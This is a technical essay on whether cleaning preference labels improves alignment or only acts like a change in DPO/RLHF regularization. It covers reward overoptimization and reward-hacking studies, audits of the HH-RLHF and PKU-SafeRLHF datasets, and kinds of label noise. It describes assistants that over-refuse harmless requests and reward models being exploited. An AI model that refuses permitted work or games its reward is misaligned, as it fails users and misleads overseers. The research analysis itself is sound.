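# Does cleaning preference labels improve alignment, or only change the effective regularization?

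## Preference training and the frontier between safety and helpfulness

Preference training is a late stage of building a language model. The developer starts with a model that already writes fluent answers and gathers many prompts with two answers each. A person or another model marks the better answer in each pair, and the developer then adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This stage shapes much of an assistant's behavior, including how closely it follows instructions and which requests it refuses.

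Some preference labels are wrong, and developers can clean the data by finding these labels and removing or reversing them. Cleaning should give a better model, but it is less clear in what sense the model gets better. Preference training has settings that trade safety against helpfulness, and changing the data can have the same effect as changing a setting. If that is all cleaning does, the developer could have trained the same model on the original data by adjusting a setting.

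### From marked pairs to a trained model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, a user might ask how to make a neighbour's dog ill without the owner noticing. One answer names a substance and a dose, while the other declines and suggests ways to settle a quarrel about barking. An annotator judging for safety should choose the second. If the annotator chooses the first by mistake, training on the pair makes the model more likely to give poisoning advice. Labelling mistakes can also make a model too cautious. When a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer, one answer might give the command and the other might refuse because of the word "kill". If a hurried annotator picks the refusal, training on the pair encourages over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

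A widely used collection of such pairs from the AI company Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), separates helpfulness from safety. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. For safety, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which counted as the rejected one. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 safety comparisons. On a sample of these, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

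To turn marks into something a computer can optimize, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score, the reward r, and makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, the margin:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At a margin of 0, each answer wins half the time, and at a margin of 2, A wins about 88% of the time. The model therefore already allows for some disagreement among annotators, who will sometimes pick the worse of two close answers.

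A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. It is usually a language model with one extra output that returns a number, and training adjusts it to make the recorded marks as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The developer then trains the language model itself to produce answers with high scores, subject to a penalty for straying from the reference model, that is, the model as it stood before preference training. The objective is

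expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The factor β sets the strength of the regularization. The higher it is, the closer the trained model stays to the reference model and the less it optimizes for reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the trained model may end up repeating a few high-scoring phrases.

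This objective has an exact solution, and most of the argument about cleaning starts from it. Write π_ref for the reference model's probabilities. For each prompt the best model is

π(answer) = π_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes a line of algebra. For any candidate model, the value of the objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of the candidate from the formula above. Divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two coincide, so no other model can do better.

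In an invented example, the reference model refuses the dog-poisoning request 20% of the time and answers it the other 80%, and the reward model scores the refusal higher by a margin of 2. With β at 1, the trained model refuses about 65% of the time. Halving β raises the refusal rate to 93%, and doubling it lowers the rate to 40%. Cutting the margin from 2 to 1 while leaving β at 1 also gives 40%, because reward and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β. So if label errors only shrink every margin by the same factor, they have the same effect as stronger regularization, and removing them has the same effect as weakening it.

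Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to dispense with the separate reward model. They solved it for the reward:

r(answer) = β log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + β log Z

Both answers in a pair share a prompt and hence share Z, so the awkward term cancels when one takes the margin. What remains is a Bradley–Terry loss written in the language model's own probabilities:

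loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

The gradient of the DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that grows the more strongly the model's ranking of the pair contradicts the label. This weighting is useful when labels are correct, because it concentrates training on the pairs the model ranks wrongly, but it also means that a mislabelled pair the model already ranks correctly pushes it especially hard in the wrong direction.

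### The frontier

A frontier is the set of reachable points where one goal can improve only if another gets worse. The simplest one in this field is between reward and divergence. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) includes a proof that the solutions of the objective above, taken over all values of β, trace this frontier. The solution for each β has the highest expected reward that any model can reach at that divergence. Changing β therefore moves the model along the curve without changing the curve. β is also the slope of the curve at each point, so a small increase in divergence raises the highest reachable reward by about β times that increase.

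The proof also implies that multiplying all rewards by a constant, or adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt, leaves the curve unchanged. Other changes generally move it, even when they keep every answer in the right order. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, proved that a reward with the right ordering is enough to make the trained model better than the reference model, but a better model can still fall short of the frontier. For example, if label errors halve the margins on some prompts and leave the others alone, the ordering stays correct, but the effect is the same as using a different β for each group of prompts. No single β can correct for that.

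Safety and helpfulness form a second frontier, and a developer has two settings for moving along it, β and the relative weight of the two goals. The developer sets the weight by multiplying the loss on safety pairs by some factor or by changing the share of safety pairs in the data. At a very high β, the trained model is just the reference model, which may be neither very safe nor very helpful, so lowering β can at first improve both. The frontier consists of the best combinations of safety and helpfulness that the developer can reach by adjusting both settings.

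Bai and colleagues varied the weight on safety through both the data mix and the loss. They held the number of comparisons at 42,000 and varied the mix from all helpfulness to all safety in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, a direct sign that the two objectives conflict. They also multiplied the safety loss by factors from 1 to 10. Raising the factor from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. These results measure the accuracy of reward models, not the behavior of an assistant, but they suggest that the tradeoff depends on model size.

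The same project also saw the problem in its assistants' behaviour. At an early stage, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything faintly sensitive, recommending therapy to users who had expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized safety and under-optimized helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, without correcting any labels. If the team had also cleaned its safety pairs at the same time, it could not have known which change caused the improvement.

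### Two claims about cleaning, and how to tell them apart

The strong claim is that cleaning preference labels moves the frontier. On this view, wrong labels destroy information about which answers are better, and no setting of β or of the weight between safety and helpfulness can restore it. A model trained on clean data can therefore be safer at the same level of helpfulness than any model trained on the raw data. The weak claim is that cleaning only moves the model along a fixed frontier. It might enlarge the margins, which acts like lowering β, or delete more safety pairs than helpfulness pairs, which acts like changing the weight. A developer who never tunes those settings may still benefit, but tuning them on the raw data could achieve the same result.

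Comparing one model trained on cleaned labels with one trained on raw labels cannot show whether cleaning improves alignment or only changes the effective regularization, since the scores would change in either case. Distinguishing the two requires training many models on each version of the data, over a range of β and weights, and comparing the whole curves.

Suppose, as an invented example, that models trained on the raw data score 80 out of 100 on safety and 60 on helpfulness, 85 and 57, or 90 and 50, depending on the training settings. The developer's usual settings produce the first model. If the same settings produce a model with scores of 85 and 57 after cleaning, the developer has gained five points of safety and lost three of helpfulness, but could have got the same result from the raw data by changing the settings. If the cleaned model instead scores 85 and 62, no raw-data model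 matches it on both scores. It is safer and more helpful than the old default, and five points more helpful than the raw-data model of equal safety.

Results close to the raw-data frontier are harder to interpret. A cleaned model at (88, 54) is just above the straight line between the raw-data points (85, 57) and (90, 50), which passes through about 52.8 at that level of safety. Cleaning might have improved the frontier, or the raw data might equally reach that point with a β that nobody tried, because real frontiers tend to bulge outward between measured points. Distinguishing these explanations requires a denser sweep of β, with repeated runs to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

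Researchers have compared training algorithms this way for years, plotting reward against divergence. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, a task where a sentiment classifier could serve as the true reward. They made 22 training runs with different degrees of caution, including four values of β for DPO, and scored each run every 100 steps. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a high reward may come with an unreasonably large divergence, so rewards should be compared at equal divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new algorithm with PPO over a range of penalties on two datasets and found nearly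 identical curves, with differences that looked mostly like noise. A test of label cleaning must also be able to show no improvement.

Comparing two whole curves can still mislead if the datasets differ in more than their errors, most obviously in size. Cleaning by removal leaves fewer pairs, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, and that more data kept helping beyond that point. Four passes over the same data made no difference, while one pass over four times as much data did substantially better. For large datasets, removing pairs may do little harm. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived and then measured a law in which the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the permitted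 divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that formula, halving a set of 300,000 comparisons reduces the gain by about 3%.

The control is to remove the same number of pairs at random and run the same sweep. The random removal should take as many safety pairs and as many helpfulness pairs as the cleaning did, or the relative weight of safety and helpfulness will differ. Bai and colleagues used a similar comparison to test whether answers from their newer models made better training data. They trained one assistant on the old set of 44,000 comparisons and another on an equally large mixture of old and new comparisons, with all other settings equal. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture, and since size was matched, data quality was the remaining explanation. Under the law of Aouad and colleagues, the divergence that a dataset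 can support depends on how many comparisons it holds, which is another reason to repeat the sweep on every dataset instead of reusing the best β from the raw one.

The experiment also needs a control for reward scale. If a reward model trained on cleaned pairs gives margins 1.5 times as large, the developer can multiply the rewards from the model trained on raw pairs by 1.5 and train again at the same β. If the result matches that of the cleaned model, cleaning has only changed the ratio r/β. This test takes less compute than a full sweep and catches the most likely false positive. When Gao and colleagues compared reward models, they similarly shifted each one so that the starting model's average score was zero, and rescaled the scores against a held-out set of comparisons.

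Many cleaning methods use a strong language model or a reward model to decide which labels are wrong. If the same judge, or a closely related model, later scores the trained models, the one trained on cleaned labels gets a higher score for matching the judge's preferences, whether or not those preferences are right. Bai and colleagues guarded against a related problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained the assistant against one and scored it with the other. The two reward models agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Bai and colleagues warned that two reward models built from similar data may share weaknesses, so human judges are the better choice where a project can afford them.

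Small changes to a judge's prompt can shift win rates by several points. When Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human judges on summaries, DPO won 47% of its comparisons with PPO under a simple prompt, 54% under a prompt that also asked about concision, and 58% with human judges. A five-point improvement reported for a cleaning method would be smaller than the seven-point difference between the two prompts.

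### The 2022 overoptimization study and what followed

Whether β only moves a model along its curve is partly an empirical question, because the proof covers the reward the model trains on, not the quality people care about. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the study that shaped opinion on this. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold reward.

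The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the small reward model's own score kept climbing, a pattern called overoptimization. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed d × (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the divergence, a and b are fitted constants, and b shrank as the reward model grew. The labels contained no errors, so cleaning them could not have prevented the decline. It happened because the reward models were too small, or trained on too little data, to copy the gold model everywhere.

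Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given divergence, much as the theory predicts, but it did not measurably improve the frontier of gold reward against divergence. The gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty just made the gold reward settle sooner, which they compared to early stopping. They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to other training settings, and noted that PPO already implicitly limits how fast the model changes.

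This is a strong early statement of the view that regularization only picks a point on a curve, and later work supports part of it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up with open models and, in half of their experiments, made 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. On the noisy data, a KL penalty alone prevented overoptimization only at a weight of 0.2, which also reduced performance considerably. They then trained five reward models from different random seeds and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With these scores, a KL weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce performance. When they instead sampled many answers and kept the best-scoring one, the five-model methods improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with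 noisy ones. So a method that corrects no labels can recover much of the performance lost to noisy labels, and any cleaning method ought to be compared with it.

DPO showed the same weakness, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes with DPO and two related losses, at seven values of β each. Win rates rose and then fell as divergence increased, and the curve from the 2022 study fitted them well. Runs with a low β often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. A model's position on its curve therefore also depends on when training stops, so a fair test of cleaning has to score intermediate checkpoints too. Correcting for answer length improved the frontier in some regions and worsened it where divergence was low,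 but did not stop the overoptimization.

Other results show where the KL penalty fails. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared a range of KL penalties with a method that restricts the model to the kinds of answers its reward model was trained on. Under the KL penalty, the gold reward rose steadily only while the model stayed close to its starting point, then declined at larger divergences. The other method avoided that decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward errors, where huge overestimates are uncommon but not vanishingly rare.

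Of the 2022 results, the claim that the KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping has held up least well. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants of three sizes on general instructions, tuning each method separately and stopping every run early. At all three sizes, training with the KL penalty still had a higher win rate than training without it (52.8% against 44.2% for the largest). These are best win rates, not rewards at equal divergence, so they don't strictly contradict Gao and colleagues, but they make it hard to call the penalty redundant. A different regularizer, which steers training away from regions where the reward changes sharply, did better than both, at 59.2%. Several developers of recent models have dropped the KL penalty where a fixed rule checks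 the answer, as in mathematics, while others keep it for stability.

In the same paper, Ackermann and colleagues tried resetting the reference model to the current model at intervals during training. When they plotted gold reward against divergence for a summarization model with 1 billion parameters, resetting did better than every value of β they tried. Its win rate was 78.1%, against 62.2% for ordinary training with a fixed penalty. In theory, resetting only weakens the regularization, because the optimal model after i rounds is the one that a single round would give with β divided by i. But that equivalence holds for the exact optimum of the objective, and real training runs end somewhere else. A proof that label noise amounts to a higher β would have the same limitation, so in practice noisy labels could give better or worse results than a higher β.

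## What counts as a wrong safety preference

Papers on label noise usually use a flip rate, ε, the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the right one. This assumes that every pair has a right label. Some pairs do, and checking them again would reveal it. Others have a right label only for a particular group of people or a particular question, and for some pairs neither label is better than the other. Published noise rates combine these cases, which helps explain why one audit reports problems in 25% of a dataset and another in more than 80%.

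### Five kinds of noise in one example

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to read the messages on a teenage son's phone without him noticing. One answer explains how to install a hidden monitoring app. The other suggests talking to him and, if that fails, using the phone's ordinary parental controls. An annotator has to mark the safer answer.

The simplest error is a slip of attention. An annotator thinks the second answer is safer but clicks the first, or has stopped reading after two hours of work. There is still a true label, because the same annotator would give it on a second look. If slips are equally likely on every pair, they are purely random noise. Careless raters are common enough to matter. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The dataset's creators judged 19 of the raters (15%) unreliable, and *GRASP* (2023), a later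 analysis of group differences, excluded them. The share of wrong labels is presumably lower than 15%, since even an unreliable rater gets many answers right.

Now suppose both answers advise a conversation and one puts it slightly more kindly. Annotators will split almost evenly. No single label is wrong, and the true preference is a probability close to one half. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that is better by a margin of 0.2 gets about 55 labels in 100, and the other 45 are evidence that the margin is small. If a cleaning method reverses those 45 labels, the reward model learns a larger margin and treats a close call as certain. The cleaning would correct no errors and only weaken the regularization on that prompt.

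Some annotators would still disagree if they were asked again a month later. When comparing the original two answers, some parents firmly believe they have a duty to check their child's phone, while others regard secret surveillance as the harm. Each annotator has a true label, but the pair of answers has none until the developer decides whose judgment counts. If 60% of annotators prefer the answer that suggests a conversation, the Bradley–Terry model fits a margin of log(60/40), about 0.4. It would fit the same margin if every annotator were nearly indifferent and chose that answer 60% of the time, so the fitted score cannot distinguish firm disagreement from near indifference.

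Other errors depend on the answer's content. The first answer might describe "enrolling the device in a management profile" without mentioning spying. Annotators who don't know the term may take it for a routine setting and mark the answer as safe. A true label exists even by their own standards, because they would change their minds once someone explained the term. Asking ten more people who don't know it would not reveal the error.

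Finally, both answers might explain how to install the hidden app, with one adding that this may be illegal. An annotator asked which answer is less harmful correctly picks the one with the warning. That label becomes wrong only if a developer takes "chosen" to mean "safe", and reversing it would teach the model to prefer the more harmful answer. Similarly, when visitors to a public model-comparison site vote against a refusal because it did not help them, their votes are wrong only if read as judgments of safety. Whether a label is correct depends on the question it answers.

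### Asking the same person twice

Repeated ratings can separate unstable judgments from lasting disagreement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for unstable judgments in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where one person scored an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers given by people who have no opinion. For example, one rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as preferences that the rater had made up on the spot. In one of these, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the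 second. Only four cases looked like confusion about the task, the category closest to accidental error.

These proportions describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't give an overall error rate, but they suggest that carelessness is a minor part of the problem. Non-attitudes may do less damage in preference pairs than in scores. If raters with no opinion are equally likely to pick either answer, their labels average out to a margin of zero, which is correct. Non-attitudes do harm when something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, influences the choice.

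Wording can also change a rater's judgment. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of these prompts that made the same request in different words. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in other technical language. That rater presumably didn't understand what the second prompt was requesting, which would make this a content-dependent error. However, there were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided that the prompts in each pair were equivalent.

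Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within each theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's ratings. The more consistent raters, whose ratios were below the median, gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five raters and recorded whether most of the panel rated each prompt above 50.

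The counts in their appendix are hard to reconcile with the headline figure. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters reversed the majority on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11. Filtering out the inconsistent raters therefore changed 11.3% of labels. The two counts together come to 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. Discarding half the raters at random would also reverse some close majorities, and a comparison with random halves would show how many.

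The consistency measure has another problem, because Li and colleagues generated their prompts at graded levels of harm, from benign to extreme, and one theme can contain both mild and severe requests. A rater who carefully distinguishes between them has a high variance within the theme and may count as inconsistent, while someone who gives 95 to everything about self-harm looks consistent and strict. That could produce part of the link between consistency and high ratings, so the filtered majority is not necessarily more accurate than the original one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their study shows that the choice of raters affects safety labels, but not that 18.6% of labels were wrong.

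### Disagreement between groups

Li and colleagues instead treat disagreement about harm in the same 15,000 ratings as information about people's values, and they looked for traits that predict it. People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more often tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. On their own, these traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, and including combinations of traits raised that to 7%. A separate model based on prompt content explained 27%. Raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the harm scale, where a safety dataset most needs reliable labels.

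Small average differences between groups of raters can hide large ones on particular prompts. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) gives an example from the DICES conversations. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The groups are small, and this is one striking conversation out of 350, but it shows how the majority label can depend on who is recruited to rate. In a pool drawn only from these two groups, a majority would choose "unsafe" only if Black raters made up more than about 41% of it.

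If a cleaning method treats the minority view as noise, the makeup of the annotator pool would determine which safety preferences count as wrong. The cleaned labels would be more uniform, and a model trained on them would fit the majority's preferences more closely. Whether that model is safer depends on whose judgment the evaluation uses.

### Audits of the Anthropic dataset

The most frequently audited preference data are Anthropic's helpfulness and safety comparisons, released publicly as HH-RLHF. In 2024 a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison checked the labels with a committee of eight public reward models. On 7.11% of pairs, none of the eight models agreed with the recorded label, and agreement was low on another 18.66%, for a total of over 25% of the dataset. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper by Yeh, Wang and colleagues from the same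 group, discusses these results as part of a broader argument for work on data quality.

To find out what lay behind the disagreement, the team reread a subset of pairs and allowed annotators to answer "both are good" or "both are bad". They identified six sources of unreliability:

- mistakes, such as choosing an answer about board games when the user had asked for other activities
- subjective questions with too little context, such as what to visit in San Diego
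- different criteria, as when one annotator values a quick answer and another a clarifying question
- different thresholds for calling an answer helpful or harmful
- harmful suggestions in both answers
- false or irrelevant material in both answers

Only the first is clearly an error. The next three involve near-ties or lasting disagreement, and the last two force a choice between bad options. Yeh and colleagues attributed 37% of the disagreements among the new annotators to thresholds, 29% to criteria, 28% to subjectivity and 2% to mistakes. The 2% figure is not an estimate for the whole dataset, because people tend to agree about an obvious mistake once they see it, so a sample of disputed pairs would contain few of them.

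The team also used the committee to produce a cleaned dataset, HH-Clean. They trained models with DPO on the original and cleaned data and scored the answers with another reward model. The average score rose from 5.30 to 7.32. Simply reversing every label with low or no committee support did slightly better, at 7.40, although many unreliable pairs had turned out on rereading to have no right answer to restore. All these runs used a β of 0.1. Cleaning changed the trained model considerably, but trying other values of β on the original labels might have produced some or all of the gain.

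In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read the answers themselves instead of using a committee of models. They developed categories from 400 conversations in the safety portion, then classified a random 10% of its 42,000 chosen answers. They judged 11.8% acceptable because the assistant declined or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. Only one researcher read each conversation, so the exact shares depend on the researchers' judgment.

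The crowdworkers did not necessarily label 43.7% of the pairs wrongly, because Anthropic had asked them only which answer was more harmful, and a harmful answer can still be the better of two. By that criterion, a confused reply also beats clear instructions for a crime. The labels may therefore be correct and still train a model to behave badly. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, an older model without safety training, on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe test prompts but also 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness portion alone. Many of these outputs were apologies for not understanding, which the researchers attribute to the failed answers among the chosen ones. Reversing labels could not fix this, because in many pairs neither answer is a good example. The developer would have to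 remove the pair or write a better answer, which adds information that the original labels did not contain.

### The PiKacHHU audit

The highest published figures come from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), which is mainly about whether DPO works better when training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. To prepare their data, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify every answer as safe or unsafe in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. The model classified 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. That left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs, which they released as PiKacHHU.

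Kumar and colleagues describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted", but their own figures contradict this. An inverted pair would have an unsafe chosen answer and a safe rejected one. The percentages for unsafe chosen answers, safe rejected answers and pairs kept add up to 100.3% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 101.8% in HH-RLHF. The excess over 100% is the share of pairs with both faults, and the other combinations follow by subtraction:

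| Verdict of GPT-4o-mini | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe (inverted) | 0.3% | 1.8% |

By this judge's assessment, the safety preference is flipped in at most a couple of percent of all pairs. Among pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, the rate is about 2% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 18% in HH-RLHF. Nearly all the other pairs that the filter removed had two safe answers or two unsafe ones, so neither answer was the only safe one. Most of HH-RLHF was never meant to compare safety. Chehbouni and colleagues found that about 73% of the full dataset consists of helpfulness comparisons, on subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, where a rejected answer can be safe and its label still correct.

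The paper's examples show how easily the two questions get mixed up. In one HH-RLHF pair, the user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected answer declines to give the address. Kumar and colleagues warn that training on such pairs would teach a model to prefer compliance to refusal. That concern is reasonable for a developer who wants only safety data, whatever the original annotator intended.

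The paper also does not show that filtering improves training. All five of its training methods use the filtered pairs, and it does not compare them with training on the raw data. The main result, a fall in harmful responses from 23.5% to 9.9% on three safety benchmarks, comes from changing the order of the examples and updating the reference model during training. The closest comparison is a separate experiment on 45,175 pairs built from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. After ordinary DPO on those pairs, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful responses 72% of the time, compared with about 22% after training on PiKacHHU. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, size and number of pairs per prompt, so the gap cannot be attributed to label quality.

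The filter removed 88% of the data, so a fair comparison with the raw data would also need a random sample of 10,931 pairs. Under the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, a cut of that size would by itself lower the achievable gain by about 10%. The filter also changed the task by removing nearly all the pairs that could teach a model to give the better of two harmless answers.

### Disagreement with a judge is not proof of error

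A model that disagrees with a label may be wrong. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and a judge model picks the right answer 85% of the time, whether or not the label is correct. The judge will dispute 8.5% of all pairs because the label is wrong and 13.5% because the judge is wrong. That is 22% of the dataset, but only 39% of the disputed labels are errors. Reversing all of them would raise the error rate from 10% to 15%, because every label would then match the judge's answer.

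A committee helps if its members make different mistakes. Going by Yeh and colleagues' descriptions, at least five of their eight reward models had been trained partly on the Anthropic comparisons they were checking. If crowdworkers regularly preferred, say, confident answers to accurate ones, those models would have learned the same preference and would score the wrong labels as correct. Such a committee is better at catching isolated mistakes than systematic ones. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the eight scored between 81% and 92% on safety comparisons but between 51% and 77% on difficult chat comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. People also disagree most about closely matched answers, so the committee is most likely to dispute labels on the comparisons it judges least reliably.

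Kumar and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against human labels. Two of them labelled 200 model answers as safe or unsafe without seeing the judge's labels, then settled their differences. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the final labels 93% of the time. Three other models agreed between 82% and 91% of the time, so a different judge could have produced a noticeably different dataset. According to the human labels, 13 of the 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had called safe were unsafe, but only one of the 100 it had called unsafe was safe. If it made similar errors on the training pairs, some of the chosen answers in PiKacHHU are unsafe too.

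The judge's leniency may also partly explain why the audits disagree. GPT-4o-mini called only 6.6% of the chosen HH-RLHF answers unsafe, whereas Chehbouni and colleagues found 43.7% harmful in the safety portion. If safety comparisons make up about 27% of the single-turn pairs, as they do of the whole dataset, at least about 12% of the chosen answers in those pairs would be harmful by the human count. Different definitions of harm and the exclusion of longer conversations could explain the rest of the gap.

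Kumar and colleagues tested their judge on answers to benchmark prompts, not on the pairs it had filtered. The same blind procedure would be more informative on a few hundred pairs where a judge disputes the recorded label. Annotators would need to see the original question, be allowed to call the answers equally good or bad, and label some pairs again after a delay. This would give an estimate of how many disputed labels are mistakes that cleaning could correct.

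## Why label noise can act like stronger regularization

Random noise, which gives every pair the same flip rate ε, is the simplest kind of label error to analyze. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. The dataset can show A as the winner for two reasons: an annotator preferred A and the label survived, or an annotator preferred B and the label flipped. Adding the two cases gives the recorded probability

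q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

When labels are flipped at random with probability ε = 0.2, a 90% preference appears in the labels as 74%, a 60% preference as 56%, and an even split stays even. The noise shrinks each preference's distance from 50% by the factor 1 − 2ε, here 0.6. The argument that noise works like regularization starts from this shrinkage.

### From flipped labels to a higher β

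In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that the best DPO model for noisy data reproduces q instead of p. Their proof uses the expected loss, so it effectively assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match every probability.

For close calls, noise multiplies every margin by about the same factor, 1 − 2ε. The logistic function is almost a straight line near zero, σ(m) ≈ ½ + m/4, so a true margin of m gives a recorded probability of about ½ + (1 − 2ε)m/4. The model therefore fits a margin of about (1 − 2ε)m.

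Since the trained model depends only on the ratio r/β, multiplying every reward by 1 − 2ε has the same effect as raising β to β/(1 − 2ε). A developer who sets β to 0.1 on data with 20% of labels flipped gets the same model as clean labels would give with β at about 0.17. To match clean labels at 0.1, the developer can either correct the labels or lower β to 0.06. If all the premises hold, adjusting β can achieve the same result as cleaning.

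The loss function leads to a similar conclusion without the straight-line approximation. Let z be the model's margin in favor of the right answer. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)) on a correct label and log(1 + e^z) on a flipped one, and the second is larger than the first by exactly z. Writing ℓ(z) for the loss on a correct label, the expected loss under noise is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + εz

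Training on noisy labels is therefore equivalent, on average, to training on clean labels with an added penalty of ε times the margin. In DPO, the margin measures how far the model has moved from the reference model in favor of the better answer, so penalizing confidence also penalizes that movement. When people disagree about which answer is better, the penalty becomes ε(2p − 1) times A's margin, where p is the share who prefer A, and it is zero when they are evenly split.

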